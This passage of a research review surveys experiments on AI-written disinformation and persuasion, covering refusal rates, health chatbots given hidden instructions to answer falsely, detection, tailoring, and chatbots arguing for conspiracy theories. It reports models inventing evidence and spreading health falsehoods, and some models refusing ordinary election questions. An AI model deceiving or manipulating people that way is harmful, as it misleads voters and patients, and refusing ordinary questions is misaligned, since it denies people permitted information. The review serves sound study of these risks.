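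Tailored texts also used more persuasion techniques. An automatic classifier found an average of 4.28 different techniques in each, compared with 3.01 in untailored texts. The tailored average covers only texts that Qwen had accepted as tailored, so it excludes failed attempts. Texts for India and Brazil had the most techniques, averaging 5.5 and 5.0, while those for the other four countries averaged fewer than 4. But Leite and colleagues compared every country with a single baseline drawn from all four languages, so the higher averages for India and Brazil may partly reflect how models write Hindi and Portuguese or how the classifier processes them.

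More techniques do not necessarily make a text more persuasive. Neither research team measured ordinary readers' beliefs before and after they read the articles, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether a tailored article changes more minds than a plain one.

### Which requests models decline

An average refusal rate hides large differences between subjects, languages and even politicians. Elections are the best example. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues sent 2,200 requests about British politics to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Half involved false information about voting in one of 50 named towns, such as a wrong date or a claim that voters can use a library card as identification. The other half involved stories about 50 members of Parliament,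 such as a claim that the member had misused campaign funds. The requests covered the stages of an operation: a news article, a biography for a fake account, a post about the news, and a reply agreeing with the post.

Many of these requests gave the fake account a left-wing or right-wing owner. These personas described the supposed writer, unlike those in the experiments above, which described the reader. The writer's apparent leaning still matters because Zaller's model predicts that readers will resist a post less if it seems to come from their own side.

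The models refused 6.8% of the requests about voting and 12.4% of those about politicians. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of either kind. These three were much more likely to refuse when the account was right-wing, and they also refused more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. Williams and colleagues did not set out to explain these differences, which may have changed in later models.

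The refusal rates were low partly because requests such as a biography for a left-wing resident of a town, or a report that a politician has approved a power station, are harmless in themselves. A model cannot detect the operation behind such a request from that request alone. Refusing more requests could also keep people from getting ordinary information, such as how to vote. Llama 2 and Gemma declined some of the 50 ordinary election questions that the researchers included for comparison.

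Models most often refused to write Leite and colleagues' narratives about religion, health and crime, and most readily wrote those about justice and the economy. Every model except Mistral refused most often in Russian, and Grok's few refusals were all in Russian. Refusals were generally least common in Portuguese and Hindi. An operation aimed at Brazil or India would therefore have met fewer refusals than one aimed at Russian speakers.

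Newer versions of a model can refuse less often than older ones. Macko's *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* tested 16 downloadable models in ten languages with the same six narratives that Zugecova and colleagues had used. Llama-3.1-70B refused 32% of requests, and its successor Llama-3.3-70B refused only 1%. Gemma-2-27B refused 21% and Gemma-3-27B only 3%, although 44% of the newer Gemma's texts carried a disclaimer. Half of the requests asked for a text arguing against the false narrative, so part of the drop came from models no longer refusing useful requests.

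Those requests for rebuttals produced about as many texts supporting the falsehood as opposing it. Macko suspects that the models were influenced by the description of each narrative, which presented it favourably. If so, an organisation that uses such models to answer disinformation would need to read the texts before publishing them.

The models tailored their text much better in English than in German or Estonian. On a scale from 0 to 3, they averaged 1.52 in English, 0.99 in German and 0.60 in Estonian. The judges were also language models, and they may themselves be weaker in Estonian. The best average, 2.21, came from Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

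### Health chatbots

Health researchers have mostly tested finished products, or models set up to behave like them, and their results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models standing instructions to answer health questions falsely, in a formal and scientific tone. A chatbot's builder writes such instructions, and users don't normally see them. The researchers then asked each chatbot ten questions twice.

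GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20, for a total of 88 out of 100. The false answers included claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Claude's 40% is a rough figure because the test used only ten questions per model, but the difference from the other four is too large to be due to chance.

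Modi and colleagues also searched OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish their own versions of ChatGPT, for chatbots that seemed to spread falsehoods. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reports that the chatbots they found gave false answers to health questions 97% of the time. That rate does not apply to the store as a whole, but the finding shows that such chatbots were available to the public.

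A chatbot with hidden instructions can fit its falsehoods to a worried person's question, though these tests did not tailor anything to a group.

Ordinary users use these models through consumer products that add filters. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues audited several such products in 2023 (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, 2024). Modi, Alex and colleagues repeated the audit on the products' successors over four days in November 2025 and added Grok (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). They sent each product 30 direct requests for health falsehoods and 60 indirectly worded ones. The table shows how many requests produced a falsehood with no correction or warning.

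| Product (model) | Direct requests (of 30) | Indirect requests (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both ran on models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, yet Copilot produced 60 falsehoods and ChatGPT none. Their versions differed, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the protection comes from what a company builds around a model. An auditor who sent only direct requests would have rated Gemini perfectly safe.

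Progress since 2023 was uneven. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot had produced falsehoods on direct request in 2023 but no longer did. Copilot, which had refused every direct request in 2023, now fulfilled almost half of them. Claude refused every request in both audits. This is good evidence that a company can make a widely used product refuse such requests reliably, at least in English and on six well-known health myths.

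### Models released in 2026

Most of the experiments above used models from 2024 or earlier, and even recent papers can report tests of older models. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested, and that a GPT-4o model in Copilot produced 70% of it over four rounds of requests. All three models were well over a year old when the paper appeared in November.

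The evidence is thinner for current models. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which one model plays a fabricator and writes posts supporting false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to write posts for 13 of 540 claims (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 declined for 3 (0.6%). GPT-5.5 and seven older or smaller models declined for none.

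Opus 5 had a 0.6% refusal rate in the simulation, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all 90 requests in the health audit. The likeliest explanation is the kind of falsehood requested. The simulation is about the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, and most such memories are harmless. Writing a post about one inside a simulation is closer to fiction than to medical fraud, so the 0.6% rate does not mean that Opus 5 would write 99.4% of the articles that Leite and colleagues requested. The contrast suggests that a refusal rate is of little use for judging a model without knowing what the model declined.

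*DeflectBench* (2026) covers misleading arguments, in which the reasoning is faulty but the individual facts may be true. Of the four models tested, Claude and GPT refused some requests and the other two almost never did. Claude and GPT also tended to refuse the same requests (correlation 0.68), while no other pair showed noticeable agreement. When Claude or GPT complied with a request for a particular fallacy, it produced a different one about half the time. These substitutions would be a nuisance to an operator, and a test that counts only refusals would miss them.

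Neither set of refusal rates separates tailored requests from untailored ones, so it is unclear whether the rise that Leite and colleagues measured when they added a persona has grown, shrunk or vanished in the models of 2026.

### Whether software or readers notice

A platform might still recognise the text as machine-written, though tailoring makes this slightly harder. Zugecova and colleagues ran three detectors on their articles. On average, the detectors caught 90.9% of the articles when the model was given no audience, 89.2% when it was given a group's name and 87.7% when it was given a description. Almost all of the fall came from the two weaker detectors. The best one caught 99.6% of the articles regardless of how much the model had tailored them.

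This test contained no human-written articles, however, so a detector could have scored 100% by labelling everything as machine-written. The researchers had set the detectors' thresholds on older data with only 73 human-written articles, so the rate of false alarms is uncertain. That rate would matter a great deal on a platform that scans millions of genuine posts.

Detectors have more trouble with short posts in many languages than with English news articles. In Macko's experiment, three detectors caught 77% of the texts on average, but only 37% of the English ones by Gemma-3-27B, one of the best models at tailoring. Tailoring a text to a platform affected detection more than tailoring it to a group. After Macko removed refusals and garbled texts, the detectors caught 93% of the remaining texts that did not suit their platform at all and 67% of those that suited it best. For groups, the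 rate fell only from 80% to 72%, and texts aimed at European conservatives were easier to detect than texts requested without a target group. Posts for Twitter were the hardest to catch, probably because short texts give a detector less to analyse.

Human readers did worse than the better detectors. Williams and colleagues showed 2,340 people in Britain a mixture of texts written by people and by one of 13 models, and asked them which were which. For nine of the models, participants judged the machine's text to be human more than half the time. Llama 3's text passed as human most often, at 62%. The models were less convincing on local material. Texts about a changed date for local elections passed as human 44% of the time on average, compared with 53% for left-wing texts about a politician and 48% for right-wing ones. The participants who judged the local texts all lived in London, which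 may have made them quicker to notice a wrong detail.

All the participants in these experiments knew that a machine had written some of the texts, and they were looking for signs of it. People scrolling through a local Facebook group would probably notice less, because they aren't looking for those signs.

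## Experiments on whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a tailored message changes more minds than an untailored one, in large part because researchers compare the tailored message with different things.

Suppose that half the residents of Nether Wick are pensioners and half are students, and that the false claim about the library chairs comes in two versions. The version about bad knees moves pensioners by 7 points on a 0-to-100 scale and students by 5. The version about exam revision moves students by 7 points and pensioners by 5. The average shift is 7 points if everyone gets the version meant for their own group, 5 if everyone gets the version meant for the other group, and 6 if everyone gets the same version.

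A researcher who compares a message matched to the reader with a mismatched one will report that tailoring adds 2 points. Compared with a single message for the whole town, the matched message adds only 1 point. Compared with no message at all, it adds 7 points, most of which have nothing to do with tailoring. A campaign should care about the 1-point gain, because its realistic alternative to tailoring is to send everybody the same good message.

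Even that gain depends on the sender knowing which group each resident belongs to. If the sender guesses correctly for three residents in four, the average shift drops to 6.5 points. Tailoring helps only when people respond differently to the same message, so it gains nothing if one version works best on both groups. Political scientists disagree about how often people's responses differ in this way.

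### Single messages

The most favourable results come from matching messages to personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants, using advertisements and political appeals written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In one experiment, 471 people chose between an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Each additional standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference for the first advertisement that was 0.29 standard deviations stronger. Matching to agreeableness, another trait, did not work. Of the 33 effects tested in the paper, 20 were statistically significant.

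Most of these tests compared a matching message with a mismatched one, like the 2-point comparison in Nether Wick. Only the last experiment included generic advertisements. In it, ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew, tailoring them to each person's strongest trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than those who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. The differences for Nike trainers were smaller and not statistically significant.

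Length may explain part of the Rome result. The three tailored examples in the paper are 95 to 120 words long, and the generic one is about 70. The participants also only stated what they would pay. In an earlier experiment, Matz and colleagues showed 320 people just one version of each message. Matching raised the ratings but had no clear effect on the sums people offered.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four British experiments in which about 2,850 participants each rated how persuasive ten political advertisements were, from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured the distance between each person's openness to new experiences and the level of openness the text should appeal to. Each extra standard deviation of distance lowered the rating of real Facebook advertisements by 0.07 or 0.08 points. The drop was 0.03 points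 for advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten and 0.01 for those that GPT-3 had rewritten, though the GPT-3 result could have been chance.

Simchon and colleagues estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. Their calculation counts anyone who rates an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, but people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their own minds. The researchers cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes or intentions, so the ratings predict these only moderately well. They also did not test a generic advertisement.

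*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) made all three comparisons in one experiment. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four American policy issues. Some participants read a message tailored to their own demographic and political traits, some read one tailored to the wrong traits, and others read the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about them. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, relative to a control group.

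| Issue | Wrong traits | Right traits | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

On NATO, messages tailored to the right traits did 4.7 points better than messages tailored to the wrong ones, but nearly 3 points worse than one generic message for everybody. A study that compared only right and wrong traits would therefore have mistakenly concluded that tailoring adds 4.7 points. On average, the gap between right traits and the generic message was small enough to be due to chance. The gap between wrong traits and the generic message was not, so tailoring to the wrong traits does seem to make a message less persuasive.

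Messages that used nine traits were no more persuasive than messages that used one, and no single trait was more useful than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument on an issue may work best for nearly everyone. They also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes, or may write something off-putting because it treats a varied group as one typical member. The second suggestion fits the tests of tailored articles described above, in which raters gave articles high scores for matching a description of seniors as nostalgic and sceptical, although no senior had checked that description.

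Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that AI-written persuasion usually shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and that tailored messages had no detectable advantage over one generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which measured charitable donations, reports that tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse in both.

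Teeny and Matz, two of the psychologists behind the personality experiments, wrote to the journal to warn against reading the GPT-4 result as proof that AI cannot improve tailored persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed. They had tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring. The personality experiments also used material such as a weekend in Rome, which can be a different product for an extravert and an introvert, while the GPT-4 experiment used policies such as sanctions on China, which are the same for everyone. Together, the experiments suggest that a matching message is usually more persuasive than a mismatched one, but that its advantage over a good generic message is small, unreliable and sometimes negative.

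### Personal data in a debate

A debate gives a persuader more chances than a single message to use what they know about the other person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 short debates with 900 participants, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

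In the best-known experiment, people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without the data. Ignoring ties, GPT-4 was therefore the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). But this comparison both replaces the human with a machine and adds the data. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could have been due to chance. Giving human opponents the data did not make them more persuasive.

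The effect of the data is the difference between GPT-4's results with and without it. The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error and changed the value to 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The result still leans towards a benefit, perhaps a large one, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

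*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) repeats the uncorrected reading, although it appeared after the correction. It cites the 81.2% as evidence of a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalisation. Its own experiment personalises the text in every persuasive condition, so it cannot show how much the personalisation contributed.

A much larger study has since measured the effect of personal data precisely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions. Most of them discussed one position with a model that tried to win them over, and they rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of using personal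 data:

- They told the model how strongly the participant agreed at the outset, and gave it the participant's written reasons.
- They trained models on conversations that included such information, together with nine further items such as age, party and political knowledge.
- They used the same information to choose the most promising of several possible replies.

On average, personal data added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the three methods added more than 1 point in any experiment. In the version published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a conversation without personal data had an effect of 8.5 points, so the data made the conversation about 5% more persuasive. This is the best available evidence that personal data makes a message slightly more persuasive.

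### What added more than personal data

The same experiments tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive. The table shows the effect before each change and what the change added, in points.

| Change | Effect before | Gain | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27 |
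| Choosing the best of several replies, downloadable models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32 |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52 |

Choosing among replies was the most successful form of post-training, which is further training that gives a finished model a particular skill or behaviour. The researchers first used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a model only to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing to its persuasiveness.

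Post-training produced its largest gain, 51%, in Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That is probably right, but Llama's replies were selected by a reward model, a much larger commercial model trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants whose opinions the researchers had measured. A small group would need a similar reward model to copy the method.

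Ordinary post-training by developers also affected how persuasive models were. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. This was a larger gain than the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

### Information density

The instruction to use facts worked better than seven alternatives, several of which came from psychological theories of persuasion. Telling stories and appealing to what other people think were less effective. Two forms of tailoring did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

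Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. At that rate, 15 extra claims would predict a gain of 4.5 points. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions and 75% among commercial models.

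The evidence that including more factual claims makes a message more persuasive is strong but indirect. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident or better organised. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but the estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

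In a later comparison of newer models, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, so a campaign could not assume that the instruction would work with every model.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, expressed conviction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong quiz answers, and an analysis of the texts suggested that the model expressed more conviction. Its advantage shrank over repeated interactions.

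Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for both mechanisms and found support only for information. The AI systems used fewer intensifying words than humans did, and adjusting for such wording did not reduce the AI's lead in persuasiveness.

The researchers also came closer to a direct test by limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed. Top competitive debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well the AI understood them. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of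 claims together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does rule out the idea that the AI won because of superior rhetorical skill that would still give it a lead at human speed.

### The cost in accuracy

As the number of claims rose, so did the number of false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

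The share of accurate claims was lower where persuasion was higher. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, the corresponding figures for GPT-4.5 were 56% and 70%. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the downloadable models by 2.2 percentage points. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

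The researchers then estimated how persuasive an operator could be by combining the best model, instruction, training and use of personal data. The average effect rose from 9.4 points to 15.9, and to about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share that were inaccurate rose from 16% to 30%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an ordinary conversation and seven in a maximally persuasive one.

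Nobody had asked the models to make false claims in those conversations. The false claims seem to be a by-product of pressing a model for more evidence than it can reliably supply, since conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Testing whether deliberate falsehoods persuade as well as truths would require separate experiments. But participants were poor at detecting the accidental ones. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

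Greater persuasiveness tends to go with lower accuracy, but not always. Among models given the same training, larger ones were more accurate, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less so. A developer could presumably train a model to be both persuasive and accurate, but the people running a disinformation campaign would have no reason to make it accurate.

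### How persuasive current models are

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This shows no clear difference between models and people, but it does not show that models fail to persuade.

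About 76% of the variation between the results was also beyond what chance would produce, so the average probably combines studies that measured different things. The studies ranged from short messages by GPT-3 to conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers analysed type of model, format and subject together, conversations were about half an SD more persuasive than single messages, but this analysis estimated five differences from only 12 results, which makes false patterns more likely. Only one of the seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, had used personal data, so the meta-analysis provides almost no evidence about tailoring. Its search ended in May 2025, so it is also out of date on the strength of models.

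Later experiments used better models and more demanding comparisons. Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) tested 12 models across three real elections, and its experiments in Canada and Poland produced the shifts of about 10 points mentioned earlier. As Chen and colleagues point out, it compared these shifts only with the effects of advertisements in older studies, which had different participants and settings.

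Chen and colleagues made the comparison more directly, in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to display, so the researchers used an estimate of 5.9 points, adjusted from an earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues. The chatbots attempted the persuasion in every conversation.

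However, a video of 30 to 60 seconds contains much less persuasive material than a conversation in which the chatbot writes about 600 words. The result shows how much each can persuade someone who sits through it, not how much each persuades per minute of a voter's attention.

The four 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments concerned British policy issues, and the debaters chose which issues to argue. The human persuaders had as much time as the AI. They also had strong incentives, since many could earn a bonus for each conversation and the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader influenced people, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

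| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
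| AI at human length and speed | Same instructions as the AI below | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | Instructions to provide information | about 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

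In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser for the charity raised it by 7 pence. An extra 21 pence is a very small sacrifice, and the result may not apply to voting.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants from the first three of the later experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An operator's conversation with a voter would therefore have far more effect on an election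 if it took place the week before than the previous winter, unless repeated conversations sustained the effect, which these experiments did not test.

### Whether weak profiles make tailoring harmless

Judging by the 0.43 points, personalised disinformation is little worse than the ordinary kind when a campaign only feeds age, sex and party into a model and sends out the results. This also makes the high tailoring scores in the earlier tests of models less alarming, because a text can mention the reader's city and generation without being any more persuasive.

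The conclusion doesn't apply to conversations. In the experiments that produced the 0.43 points, the models without personal data were still talking to the person and could answer objections. In the first of the 2025 experiments, the personal data consisted of the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, much of which a chatbot could learn by asking. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much personal data adds when a chatbot can already respond to the person, not how much the ability to respond adds.

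A chatbot can also correct wrong guesses about a reader during the conversation, whereas a leaflet gets no feedback. These guesses matter because sending people the wrong version of a message roughly halved its effect in the GPT-4 experiment. If a chatbot takes a retired union organiser for a conservative, the person's replies will soon reveal the mistake.

It is harder to tell how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on responding to what each person says. Conversations were 2.9 points more persuasive than single messages with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, but they were also longer and had room for more claims. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction in their smaller experiments. Deep canvassing also did worse than it should have if drawing people out were the main reason conversations persuade. A good test would give two groups conversations of equal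 length with the same number of claims. The model would answer one group's objections and show the other group replies written for somebody else. None of the experiments described here did this, so the claim that a chatbot persuades by answering each person's objections remains plausible but unproved.

Making more claims may even be a substitute for tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better: each claim may add a little, a large number may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the last reason is right, a model doesn't need to work out which argument suits each reader. It can make many claims and let readers find the ones that convince them. This would require no personal data, and an observer looking for tailored text would find none.

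The researchers paid people to read or talk, so these experiments could not test whether tailoring helps a message get attention. Field experiments would be needed to show whether people have such conversations outside a study.

Privacy law may do little to make political chatbots less persuasive. The estimate from the largest study suggests that if a regulator kept all personal data away from them, a conversation that would have moved people by 8.9 points would still move them by 8.5.

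## Experiments on whether falsehoods persuade as well as truths

Most of the experiments described so far let the models argue honestly, usually about policies on which reasonable people disagree, and any false claims were a by-product. A chatbot used for disinformation has to persuade people of something untrue, which could be harder or easier than honest persuasion.

Persuading people of a falsehood would be harder than persuading them of a truth if they can tell strong arguments from weak ones, since true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. But if people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, a liar can invent whatever evidence sounds most convincing, which would make falsehoods easier to argue for. A liar can also support a false conclusion with true evidence. In Nether Wick, a chatbot could support the claim about the library chairs with a forged memo,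 or it could mention, truthfully, that the library has ordered standing desks and stopped repairing broken chairs. An experiment on invented evidence therefore tests something different from an experiment on false conclusions.

### Early experiments with GPT-3

The first experiments mainly compared machine-written falsehoods with human-written ones. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked people to judge whether tweets were accurate and whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. According to Tech.co's *ChatGPT Makes Spotting Fake News Impossible for Most People*, nearly 700 people took part, and the 220 tweets covered subjects such as vaccines, 5G and evolution. GPT-3's accurate tweets were easier to understand than those of real users, and its false ones were more compelling. Participants could not tell which tweets came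 from GPT-3. Because their task was to recognise disinformation, the study measured how often tweets fooled them and did not test whether the tweets changed their minds.

In *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that articles by GPT-3 persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Iran or Russia. When a person edited the instructions and picked the best results, the articles were on average at least as persuasive as the real propaganda, according to a policy brief by Goldstein and colleagues. This is good evidence that even a model from 2020 could do much of a propagandist's writing. But the experiment compared propaganda with other propaganda, so it can't show whether an honest article would have persuaded readers better.

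### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot arguments for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and participants typically sent it four or five messages before rating their belief again.

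An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so when the chatbot argued for a theory, it was nearly always arguing for a falsehood. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it took. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and how many of the chatbot's claims in favour of the theory were false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it (%) |
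|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 |

When the chatbot was allowed to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. In the experiment with GPT-4o without safeguards, the upper end of the confidence interval for the truth's average advantage was about one point. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people slightly further towards the theory than away from it, and Gemini did the reverse. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference because the standard version already argued for the theory in 97% of conversations.

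The experiments had no control group that chatted with a model about an unrelated subject. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change in belief in such groups. That seems reasonable, and the missing control group would not explain why belief moved in opposite directions.

The share of claims that were false was about twice as high for Gemini and Grok as for Claude, but Gemini and Grok were no more persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the percentages of false claims include statements of the theory itself as well as the evidence for it. Still, the comparison fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

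Costello and colleagues found one possible advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. They suggest that the false case for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some merit, while the true case against it persuaded fewer people but led them to abandon the theory more completely. The scale may explain part of this difference, because participants started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

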